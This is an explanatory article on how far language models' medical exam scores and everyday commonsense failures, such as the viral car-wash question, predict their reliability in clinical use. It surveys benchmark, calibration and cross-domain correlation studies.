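# What a language model's performance in one domain says about another, and how far to trust it in high-stakes use

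## The two inferences: from exam success to fitness, and from a silly mistake to unfitness

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and produces text in reply to what a user types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Most older medical software did one job, such as reading a heart trace, and a hospital could test it on that job. A language model will attempt almost any task someone can put into words. Nobody can test it on all of those tasks, so people guess how it will do on most of them from the few they have seen it do.

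Two of these guesses are common in medicine. One is that a clinic can use a model because it passes the questions doctors must pass to get a licence. The other is that nobody should trust a model with a diagnosis because it gets an everyday question wrong, for instance by advising someone to walk to a nearby car wash when they need to bring the car. Both use performance in one domain to judge performance in another that nobody has checked.

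Strong exam results are driving much of the interest in putting these models into clinics, according to *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026). *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) accepts that models score almost perfectly on licensing exams but denies that this makes them fit to sort patients without a clinician. One reason it gives is that models that did well on written cases did much worse when members of the public described the problem themselves. Its objection covers only this unsupervised use, not tools that assist a doctor.

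### Why both inferences work for people

Both inferences are good when made about a person. Someone who sits the US Medical Licensing Examination has been to medical school, has usually seen patients under supervision, and knows that washing a car requires a car. The examiners test a small part of what a doctor needs and rely on candidates who pass to have the rest. A silly mistake is also informative, because human abilities build on one another. People learn about everyday objects before arithmetic and arithmetic before calculus, so an adult who lacks a basic ability probably lacks some more advanced ones too.

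*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) compares the way people judge a model's abilities to the way they judge each other's expertise. Someone who sees a model answer college physics questions may expect it to manage elementary maths, but will conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. The paper's survey data also suggest that a right answer to a simple question about colour has little effect on how well people expect a model to do on a hard chemistry question, while a wrong answer is more likely to change their expectations.

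Language models do not acquire their abilities in the order humans do, and some evidence suggests that their relative strengths don't follow that order either. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates the strengths of several AI systems, including two Gemini 3 models, on eight dimensions. Semantic memory (stored knowledge of facts and meanings) and language are among the strongest, while action planning and object permanence (the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight) are among the weakest. This is certainly not the order in which a child develops, since infants have object permanence before they can talk. The rankings compare a system's abilities with each other, so a low rank does not mean that the system is bad at something in absolute terms.

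One explanation, from *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), is that our expectations about how ability in one task carries over to another rest on the mental processes behind human performance, and that current models lack some of these processes, such as the self-monitoring that lets a person notice a mistake and recover. If so, these expectations will be unreliable even where the model performs well. The paper assumes this link more than it demonstrates it, and medical skill and everyday sense may still go together in models to some degree.

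### What a score measures

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The usual one for medical licensing is MedQA, whose English test set has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US exam. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues tested models on the whole set in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. GPT-6.1 Sol got 96.86% right, Gemini 3.8 Flash 96.78% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 95.13%. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) lists a pass mark of 60%, a human expert score of 87%, and 86.1% for GPT-4 in 2023. So the best models are close to a perfect score, at least on this exam. On MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the best score that Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded in September 2026 was 83.8%,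 below the expert score of 90%.

*Competence* is the ability to do a kind of task correctly across its ordinary variations, not just in some instances. A model can pick the correct option because it worked through the case, because the option looked familiar next to the other three, or because it met the question in training, and its score is the same either way. To separate these explanations, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models the same 2,576 questions from three exam benchmarks with and without the options. Mean accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. A human candidate would presumably lose marks too, but a doctor who needs four suggestions before she can name the disease is less competent than her exam result implied.

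They also showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reproduce the hidden question, as a rough test of memorisation. The best models managed this for about a quarter of the questions, though that figure may include some they had not memorised but guessed from distinctive options. On multiple-choice questions that a model could not reproduce, its accuracy was 7.4 percentage points lower on average. Familiarity with the questions probably helps, but it does not account for most of the score.

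*Reliability* is how often a system is right on the cases it actually meets, including when someone gives it the same case repeatedly. A stable average score can hide changes in individual answers. Freyer and colleagues tested ordinary language models and also "decision models", which return a choice among set options with a probability for each and write no prose. One decision model, Solar Decide, scored 82.64%, 82.33% and 82.80% in three runs over the same questions, but on about one question in thirteen it did not choose the same option all three times.

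*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, to cover consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in the input, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm a failure does. It studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software. Its consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If two systems are both right 80% of the time, one that fails the same fifth of the tasks on every attempt scores 1, while one that has a 20% chance of failing any task on each attempt scores 0.36. A hospital could find out which tasks the first system fails and route them elsewhere, but it couldn't do this with the second.

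The *deployment distribution* is the mix of cases a system is given in use. It may differ from the mix in a benchmark. Every MedQA question, for example, is written to contain enough information for an answer, but a patient's record often lacks it. Users also shape the mix by choosing what to hand over. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. One can do nothing else, and its user notices, gives it only arithmetic, and gets a right answer every time. The other can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, fails at single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve the advanced problems, concludes that it can do maths, and gives it all three kinds. If the three come up equally often, the more capable model is right only two times in three, so it does worse in use.

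That gap in the middle of its mathematical ability is an example of *jaggedness*, or uneven ability that does not match what people find difficult, so that a model does hard tasks and fails easy ones. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) uses "jagged competence" similarly, for strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Gans also makes the point that matters most to a user, that people can see a model's average quality but usually cannot see how good it is at the task in front of them.

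Gans imagines a bridge that alternates between short spans of 2 metres and long spans of 8 metres, where the long ones sag. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Only half the spans are long, but a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on them, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres. This makes the whole bridge safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the weaker spans. This is a theoretical model, not a measurement of a real system, but it shows how average scores can rise while the surprises continue.

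### The model's confidence and the user's trust

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Freyer and colleagues report results for two decision models on answers to which each assigned a probability of at least 90%. The average stated probability was 98.2% for JEV and 97.9% for Solar Decide, but 98.3% of JEV's answers were right, compared with 89.2% of Solar Decide's. The stated probabilities alone would not have been enough to detect this difference in accuracy.

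Larger gaps between confidence and accuracy are easy to find among weaker models. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) reports results for four open models, including Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, on the MIR, the exam for specialist training places in Spain. Their mean confidence was between 91% and 99%, while their accuracy was between 62% and 76%.

*Calibrated trust*, unlike a model's calibration, is a property of the user. It means relying on a system as much as its reliability on the task at hand warrants. A nurse who has checked a few hundred of Solar Decide's answers, and has learned that "98%" from this system means roughly nine in ten, can trust it to the right degree even though the model is poorly calibrated. A doctor who ignores JEV's probabilities and accepts all its answers has misplaced trust in a well-calibrated model. Good calibration still makes the user's job easier,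 and Rabanser and colleagues note that poor calibration leads people to trust too much or to hold back needlessly. On the bridge that Gans describes, a user with calibrated trust can see where the supports are, so they can cross the short spans, avoid the long ones, and benefit from a bridge that a blindfolded walker would be right to refuse.

### How sure is sure enough

How much reliability a use requires depends on what an error costs. Let a correct answer be worth 1, let an error cost α, and let not using the system be worth 0. Write b for the probability that the system gets the case right. On average, using it is then worth

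b × 1 − α × (1 − b).

Use pays when this is at least 0. Multiplying out gives b + αb − α ≥ 0, so b(1 + α) ≥ α, and therefore

b ≥ α / (1 + α).

The right-hand side is the *cost threshold*. Vafa and colleagues apply the same rule to a person deciding whether to give a question to a model, and their example of a serious error is unsound medical advice.

The table gives the threshold for three values of α. Its last column shows how many test cases in a row a system would have to get right, with no errors, before a sceptic could rule out at the usual 5% level that its true success rate is only at or below the threshold. (A system that is right half the time gets five in a row about 3% of the time.)

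| Cost of an error, α | Cost threshold | Error-free cases in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 9 | 90% | 29 |
| 99 | 99% | 299 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives the same threshold from a scoring rule. It proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. The deduction is 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9, which are the first two values of α in the table. Most benchmarks deduct nothing for mistakes. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine mark answers only as right or wrong, so a guess always scores at least as well as "I don't know". Freyer and colleagues likewise counted a refusal as an error. Such scores don't show whether a model would decline to answer when it should.

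Assigning zero to "not using the system" is a simplification. If the alternative is worth v, the threshold becomes (α + v)/(1 + α). With α = 9 and a decent alternative worth 0.5, such as a nurse on the telephone, the system has to be right 95% of the time instead of 90%. If the alternative is no care at all, v may be negative, and at v = −1 the threshold drops to 80%. People who disagree about whether a medical chatbot is good enough may well agree about how it performs but disagree about the value of the alternative.

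When a tool suggests titles for a talk, a bad suggestion takes only a second to skip. If α is 0.1, the threshold is about 9%, and an afternoon of trying the tool out is plenty of evidence. The stakes are much higher for a triage tool, which decides how urgently a patient needs care. Sivanathan and colleagues describe triage as a decision in which one catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms. An unnecessary scan wastes money and time, but sending home a patient with bleeding around the brain may kill her. An α of 99 may even be too low for that error. A run of good answers long enough to justify using the title tool is very weak evidence for the triage tool, and the 299 cases in the table count only if they resemble the patients the tool will assess. Even a 99% success rate would not be enough on its own, because the remaining 1% could consist entirely of missed emergencies, so the evidence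 for a triage tool has to count those misses separately.

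## How a model gets an easy everyday question wrong

The car wash question dates from February 2026, when a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that a car needed washing and a car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, according to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

This is a *commonsense question*, one that needs only everyday knowledge of objects, people and purposes. The *hidden constraint*, the unstated fact that decides the answer, is that the car has to be at the car wash. The short distance is a *salient cue*, a prominent detail that suggests an answer, and in this case it suggests the wrong one, walking.

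### One question, 53 models and 10,000 people

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) put the question to each model and had it choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 models chose "drive", the correct answer. Wunderlich then repeated the question ten more times with every model, and only five chose "drive" each time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 was right in seven of the ten runs, and 33 models were never right. Even ten correct runs out of ten are fairly weak evidence of reliability, because at the usual 5% significance level they rule out only a true success rate of about 74% or less.

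Wunderlich ran the test for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through a single service. The post also recommends Opper's tools for giving models more context, so Opper has something to gain from showing that models are unreliable. But it has released the data from every run, and Li and colleagues also found that most of the models they tested on the question preferred walking.

Many people get the question wrong too. Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, put the same two-way choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten runs. The respondents had two buttons and little reason to think hard, so some probably answered wrong because they rushed. Others may have read the question differently.

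The models' written reasons show why a single right answer proves little. On the first run Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, correctly chose "drive". Its stated reason was that walking burns calories, that producing food to replace them takes energy, and that walking 50 metres therefore pollutes more than driving. In all ten repeat runs it gave the same argument but chose "walk". One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers included the relevant fact, that someone might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, but still recommended walking.

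In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, Chris Hay, a scientist at the company, attributes most of the failures to smaller models and to models with "thinking" switched off, which answer without first writing out a chain of reasoning. Some of Wunderlich's results fit this explanation. Grok-4-1 was right in eight of ten runs with reasoning and in none without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, and Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right. Reasoning seems to help some models a lot, but it isn't enough in general.

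### How the distance outweighs the constraint

Counting right answers doesn't show what produces them. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities behind the answers, using seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The researchers gave each model the question, added a marker for the final answer, and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

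s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

This is a *log-odds score*. It is positive when the model gives walking a higher probability than driving, negative when it gives driving the higher probability, and 0 when the two are equally likely. Each extra point multiplies the odds for walking by about 2.7, so a score of +2 means odds of roughly 7 to 1.

They then varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop as a control. Buying coffee doesn't require a car, so it makes sense to walk when the shop is near and drive when it is far. Distance shouldn't matter for the car wash. If the hidden constraint determined the answer, the car-wash score would stay below 0 at every distance and its curve would be flat.

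None of the seven models had a flat curve. The car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve (correlation 0.80 to 0.97), but was lower by a roughly constant amount, averaging from 2.0 to 10.1 points depending on the model. So in every model the need to bring the car counted in favour of driving, but only as one consideration to set against the short distance. In six of the seven models, the distance counted for more at close range.

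GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the exception, and it shows how a model can be right without treating the constraint as decisive. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was about +0.9, a weak preference for walking. The constraint lowered its scores by about 2.5 on average, which predicts a score of about −1.6, or "drive", for a car wash at the same distance. The measured score was −2.1, because the shift varies with distance. The table compares this model with two that got the question wrong.

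| Model | Coffee at 10 m | Average shift from the constraint | Car wash at 10 m | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.5 | −2.1 | Drive |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | −2.9 | +4.9 | Walk |
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | −10.1 | +12.8 | Walk |

The constraint shifted Qwen3-32B's score slightly more than GPT-OSS-120B's, and it shifted the small Qwen3-4B's score the most. Scores are not strictly comparable between models, because some give more extreme probabilities than others, but GPT-OSS-120B does not seem to have given the constraint unusual weight. It started with almost no preference for walking, so a modest shift was enough for it to answer correctly.

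The test result also depends on the distance chosen. The six failing models switched to "drive" somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Someone who asked about a car wash 5 kilometres away would probably have got the right answer from all seven and concluded that the models understood the problem.

GPT-OSS-120B's success did not carry over to other tests either. In Wunderlich's test, where it had to write a reason, it was right in one run out of ten. That test differed from the one where it succeeded in wording and distance as well as format, so it is hard to say which difference caused the worse result. In a broader set of hidden-constraint questions that Li and colleagues gave to 14 models, it had the lowest accuracy.

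Li and colleagues repeated the sweep with a petrol station and a tyre shop, and found the same pattern. The tyre shop is a poor example, because the user has a flat tyre and the paper elsewhere lists driving on a flat tyre as a mistake. Li and colleagues claim only that the answers behave as if distance and constraint were added together, and they did not examine the computation inside the models. They also scored the answer without letting the model generate any text first, so their curves describe a model's immediate answer better than the answer it would give after reasoning at length.

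### Taking the constraint away

A model that always recommends driving will pass the car wash test every time. To tell it apart from a model whose answer depends on whether the car needs to be there, a tester can ask a second question in which it doesn't. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash counter, for example, walking is the sensible choice.

Li and colleagues turn this into a measure. Let p₁ be how often a model picks the more demanding option, such as driving, when the constraint applies, and let p₀ be how often it picks that option when the constraint is absent. *Selectivity* is the difference:

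S = p₁ − p₀.

A model that drives only when it needs to has S = 1 − 0 = 1. One that always drives has S = 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always walks also has S = 0. The researchers call p₀ the rate of *over-activation*, which means acting on a constraint that is not there.

Their first large test did not yet measure this well. It has 500 prompts, built around several kinds of hidden constraint. In *presence* constraints, something has to be at the destination, as the car does. In others, the means cannot do the job (such as carrying a sofa home on foot), the place does not offer the service, the shop is closed, or some other precondition fails. The 14 models were right 84.2% of the time on the basic prompts where a constraint applied. Their accuracy was only 61.5% on presence constraints, compared with 82 to 93% on the other kinds. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy again depended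 on the cue, rising from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one.

The 500 prompts include versions without the constraint, but these often differ from the originals in other ways too, including an average difference of ten words in length. Any of those differences could change the answer. So the researchers built a second test, CORE-100, with 100 pairs of nearly identical questions. In one pair, the only edit replaces "couch" with "lamp", which is light enough to carry. They ran ten models on the test in July 2026, seven times per question. The table gives results for seven of the ten, with human raters for comparison. The last column covers only the 16 presence scenarios.

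| | Picks the demanding option when the constraint applies | Picks it when the constraint is absent | Selectivity | Right on presence constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
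| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfect on questions where a constraint applies, but it picked the demanding option in 18% of cases where nothing called for it, which put it fourth among the ten models on selectivity. All ten made this error more often than they missed a real constraint, so a test with only car-wash-style questions would overstate how well all of them perform.

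DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than the human raters, at 0.876 against 0.867, but the gap means little because the human score is well within the model's uncertainty range (0.82 to 0.92). The human score is also biased upward, because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep.

By July 2026, some models no longer made errors like the car wash one, but others made them often. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right, while GPT-5.4 got fewer than half right. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

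Over-activation can also affect grading. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark a sample of the answers and told it which constraint each scenario was about. On the versions without the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, all its marks were accurate. A tester who uses a model as a grader could easily mistake the grader's errors for a weakness in the model being tested.

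### Whether the question is unfair

Some people who saw the viral answers blamed the question for leaving too much out. IBM also suggests that odd answers are to be expected when a question is deliberately unclear. A model could respond with a clarifying question, but Marina Danilevsky, another IBM researcher, thinks people would find constant questions maddening.

The human ratings on CORE-100 are good evidence against this objection, at least for that test. Five people judged each version of each scenario, and they could pick one of the two actions or answer "both", "depends" or "neither". Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the action and no more than one declined to choose. Across the ratings, people picked the demanding option 96.5% of the time when the constraint applied and 9.8% when it did not. If the questions were unclear, people would not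 agree this often, and their answers would not flip when a couch was replaced with a lamp.

The case is weaker for the car wash question itself. Of the 141 scenarios the researchers drafted, 15 failed the human checks even after a rewrite, and one of these has the same identifier as the car wash scenario in the 500-prompt test. It may have failed for a reason other than disagreement about driving, such as awkward wording in the version without the constraint. But the failure, together with the 28.5% of Rapidata's respondents who chose "walk", suggests that the viral question is not the clearest example of its kind. The ratings support the general finding about hidden constraints better than they support any conclusion from this one question.

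### Details that should not matter

In the car wash pairs, the model's answer often stays the same when a fact that matters changes. Models' answers can also change a great deal when only irrelevant details change, as Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*.

Their basic problem is to work out how many sisters Alice's brother has, given that Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. Using different small numbers doesn't make the problem harder, but the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was right almost every time with one set of numbers and almost never with another, over 60 trials each. The researchers then asked how many girls there are in the family, which requires the same sum. Models that had failed the original problem mostly got this right with all the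 numbers. So they could read the problem and add one, but whether they did so when asked about Alice's brother depended on the numbers.

Models trained to reason at length did better on average, but their scores still varied. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of difficult school mathematics problems, but 58.8% on a version of the Alice problem that involves friends. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are useful mainly as history and as an example of the method.

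The same work shows what can happen once a puzzle becomes famous. The researchers published the Alice problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month later and solved it almost perfectly, but did badly on a close variant that had not yet been published. The researchers suspect that the original problem had entered the training data. They could not check this directly, but they produced a similar result by training a small Llama model on examples of the original problem. Its score on that problem rose from near zero to near-perfect, but it still failed the variant.

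Models have probably learned the car wash question too. Danilevsky says that it no longer works as a challenge, because it is all over the internet and "it's been learned". If so, a new model's correct answer to it is hardly evidence of anything, and only new questions with the same structure are worth asking. The newest models in any of these studies date from about April 2026, so the results don't establish how later models do, including those with the near-perfect exam scores that Freyer and colleagues reported.

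*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) includes two of those April models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It uses the term *salience bias* for the tendency to work with prominent details while overlooking what the task requires. Wu, Xue and colleagues wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but full of numbers that invite a calculation. In one, the user wants to move 300 kilograms of sand in an ordinary funnel and asks how many trips it will take and what it will cost. A good response points out that the sand will run out of the bottom.

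Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, while eight of the 12 models avoided it less than 30% of the time. These rates don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because the researchers kept rewriting the requests until models failed and selected the ones that caused failures. The models they used for this included Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The comparison within the test is more informative. Models avoided the trap less often when requests contained more numbers.

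In many responses the model mentioned the problem and then did the calculation anyway. GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, did so on 44.0% of the requests and properly declined on 27.1%. Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it. To test this, they took responses of this kind from four models and asked each model separately, with no task attached, whether the impossible premise was realistic. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. That is not very surprising, since those responses had already mentioned the problem, and it leaves open whether the models had the knowledge in the many cases where the response never mentioned it.

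### What prompting can fix

If a model has the knowledge but fails to use it, better instructions might fix the error. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested this by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. With no instructions, the model recommended walking in all 20 trials. Jo then told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, before making a recommendation, and it recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials.

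Background facts helped much less than the four steps. When Jo left out the steps but told the model what car the user had and that it was parked in the driveway, the model was right in 6 of 20 trials. The second step seems to explain the difference. In all 17 successes with the four steps, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described a trip for the person. Once the model had written that the car must get there, "drive" was the natural continuation.

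This effect is large, but it comes from one model and one question, and it did not hold when the setting changed. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 trials with the short four-step prompt. Jo then put the same four steps inside a working interview-coaching product's prompt, which is more than 60 lines long. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile, and in six with another.

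Jo's explanation is that the long prompt encourages the model to give its answer first. A language model writes one word at a time, each based on the words before it, so reasoning that follows the answer comes too late to change it. One response did begin with "walk", then worked through the four steps and ended by advising the user to drive. The explanation is plausible, but Jo did not test it by removing only the answer-first instructions. The long prompt also told the model to play a candidate in a job interview, which may have distracted it. And since Jo did not ask Sonnet 4.6 the bare question, some of its perfect score may be due to the newer model rather than the four steps.

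Wu and colleagues report that adding one instruction, to check first whether the tools and conditions would allow the task at all, raised GLM-5.1's success rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. However, every request in their test is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. The test would need some feasible requests to show whether the models judged better or just objected more often.

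Paired questions can separate the two. Li and colleagues used them to test three general prompts on four models. The prompts told the model to think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, or break the goal into steps. Of the 12 combinations, only breaking the goal into steps with DeepSeek R1 produced a statistically significant gain in selectivity, of 0.041. On the 500-prompt test, listing conditions had raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten runs from 65.8% to 74.8%. But on CORE-100, the same instruction left its accuracy almost unchanged where a constraint applied and made it slightly more likely to act on constraints that were absent.

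A fourth prompt made performance worse. It asked the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable, a plausible way to expose a hidden constraint. DeepSeek R1 still answered almost all the constrained questions correctly, but its over-activation rose by 31 percentage points and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. A test without the second half of each pair would not have detected this harm.

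Stating the missing fact outright did help the weaker models. When Li and colleagues added a clause saying, for example, that the couch was far too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%, while an irrelevant clause about the couch's fabric made no difference. A user can add such a clause only if they already know which fact decides the question, so this doesn't help someone who is relying on the model to notice it.

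## How far ability in one domain predicts ability in another

People who ask whether a silly everyday mistake predicts anything about how a model will do in medicine are often asking two questions at once. The first is whether models with higher commonsense scores also have higher medical scores. The second is whether a given model that has failed an everyday question is more likely to get a particular medical case wrong.

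Language models' scores in different domains seem to rise and fall together quite strongly from one model to another, but a model's failure on one question seems to be very little help in predicting how it will do on a particular question in another domain. Similarly, schools with good maths results usually have good history results too, but that doesn't help anyone predict whether a pupil who has just got a sum wrong will know the date of a particular battle.

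### Extracting a general factor

To study how far ability in one domain predicts ability in another, researchers build a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out. Then they find the weights (with squares that sum to 1) that make a weighted sum of the columns vary as much as possible from model to model. This sum is the *first principal component*. If all the weights are positive, a model with a high sum tends to do well on every benchmark, and researchers call the component a *general factor*. The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who proposed in 1904 that a single "general intelligence" explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

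With K benchmarks the total variance is K, because each column has a variance of 1. If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first component has a variance of 1 + (K − 1)r, and its share of the total is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

The first principal component would explain 20% of the variance in scores on five unrelated benchmarks, and 60% if every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that it explained 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, which corresponds to a typical correlation of nearly 0.9.

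The share differs between samples of models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed models released between 2020 and early 2023, many of them versions of GPT-3. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used base models, which have had no training in following instructions. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023, later revised) used scores taken from the Hugging Face website in March 2024.

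| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the variation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for the first component |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% for the first component, about 97% for the first three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for a general factor |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% for three separate factors |

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research organisation Epoch AI ran the same kind of analysis on newer benchmarks, all created since 2023. The first component accounts for about half the variance.

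These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some of the studies use factor analysis, which allows for error specific to each test, and others use principal components, which don't. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between findings of one factor and of three partly to sets of tests that cover too few of the relevant abilities. The conflict is milder than it looks. Burnell and colleagues interpret their three factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text), and the first two correlate at 0.51. Their statistical model also fits the data poorly, which is unsurprising with 29 language models.

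A general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in human test results, according to Ilić and Gignac. By this measure, language models' abilities are at least as strongly related to one another as people's are. This is compatible with jaggedness, because a general factor describes differences between models. Rescaling each benchmark's scores discards information about how hard the benchmark is for models on average. If every model did very well on exams and badly on everyday questions, the general factor could be just as strong, because the models with the best exam scores could still be the least bad at everyday questions.

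### Commonsense scores and medical scores

Ilić and Gignac report a direct correlation between commonsense and health. Their commonsense data include HellaSwag and Winogrande. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to bath a dog. In Winogrande, it completes a sentence by working out which thing the sentence refers to. For example, if John moved the couch from the garage to the backyard to create space, the garage is small. Their health test has 719 questions on clinical knowledge, medical genetics, ageing and sexuality.

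Health scores correlated with HellaSwag scores at 0.83 and with Winogrande scores at 0.90. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line prediction would capture 69% of the variation in health scores using HellaSwag and 81% using Winogrande. So for models of early 2024, ability in one domain fairly clearly predicted ability in another.

Health scores correlated even more strongly, though, at 0.98, with a test of international law, business ethics and philosophy, so commonsense has no special connection to medicine in these data. The sample included many weak models, and the average health score was only 50%. That wide range of ability makes the correlations higher than they would be among the few models a hospital would consider.

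HellaSwag and Winogrande are also quite different from the car wash question, because they don't set a salient cue against a hidden constraint. No published study seems to have correlated scores on hidden-constraint questions with medical scores.

A model's rank on one medical exam can predict its rank on general benchmarks better than it predicts its rank on another country's medical exam. Kweon, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *KorMedMCQA*, evaluated 59 models on Korea's licensing exams for doctors, nurses, pharmacists and dentists. The models' ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with their ranking on MedQA, a benchmark of US medical licensing questions. MedQA's rank correlation was 0.93 with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 0.91 with the reasoning puzzles of BIG-Bench Hard. Differences in language and law each explain part of the gap. When licensed professionals reviewed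 200 questions that at least two of three leading models had got wrong, they attributed 34% of the errors to ignorance of Korean regulations.

*FDARxBench* (2026), a benchmark on the US Food and Drug Administration's assessment of generic drugs, reports that across ten models, those with higher MedQA scores tended to do worse on questions that require combining several pieces of information (a correlation of −0.41). The paper describes this as telling but notes that with ten models, only correlations beyond about ±0.63 are statistically significant. The usual confidence interval for −0.41 runs from a strong negative correlation to a weak positive one, so the result is weak evidence of a negative relation.

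*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It ranks 71 models on medical exam questions and compares the ranking with other kinds of evaluation. The paper reports Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column converts tau to the share of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

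| Compared with the exam ranking | Models in both | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, part of the exam itself | 71 | 0.90 | 95% |
| Medical safety | 14 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Open-ended clinical questions | 12 | 0.49 | 74% |
| Summarising clinical notes | 14 | −0.28 | 36% |

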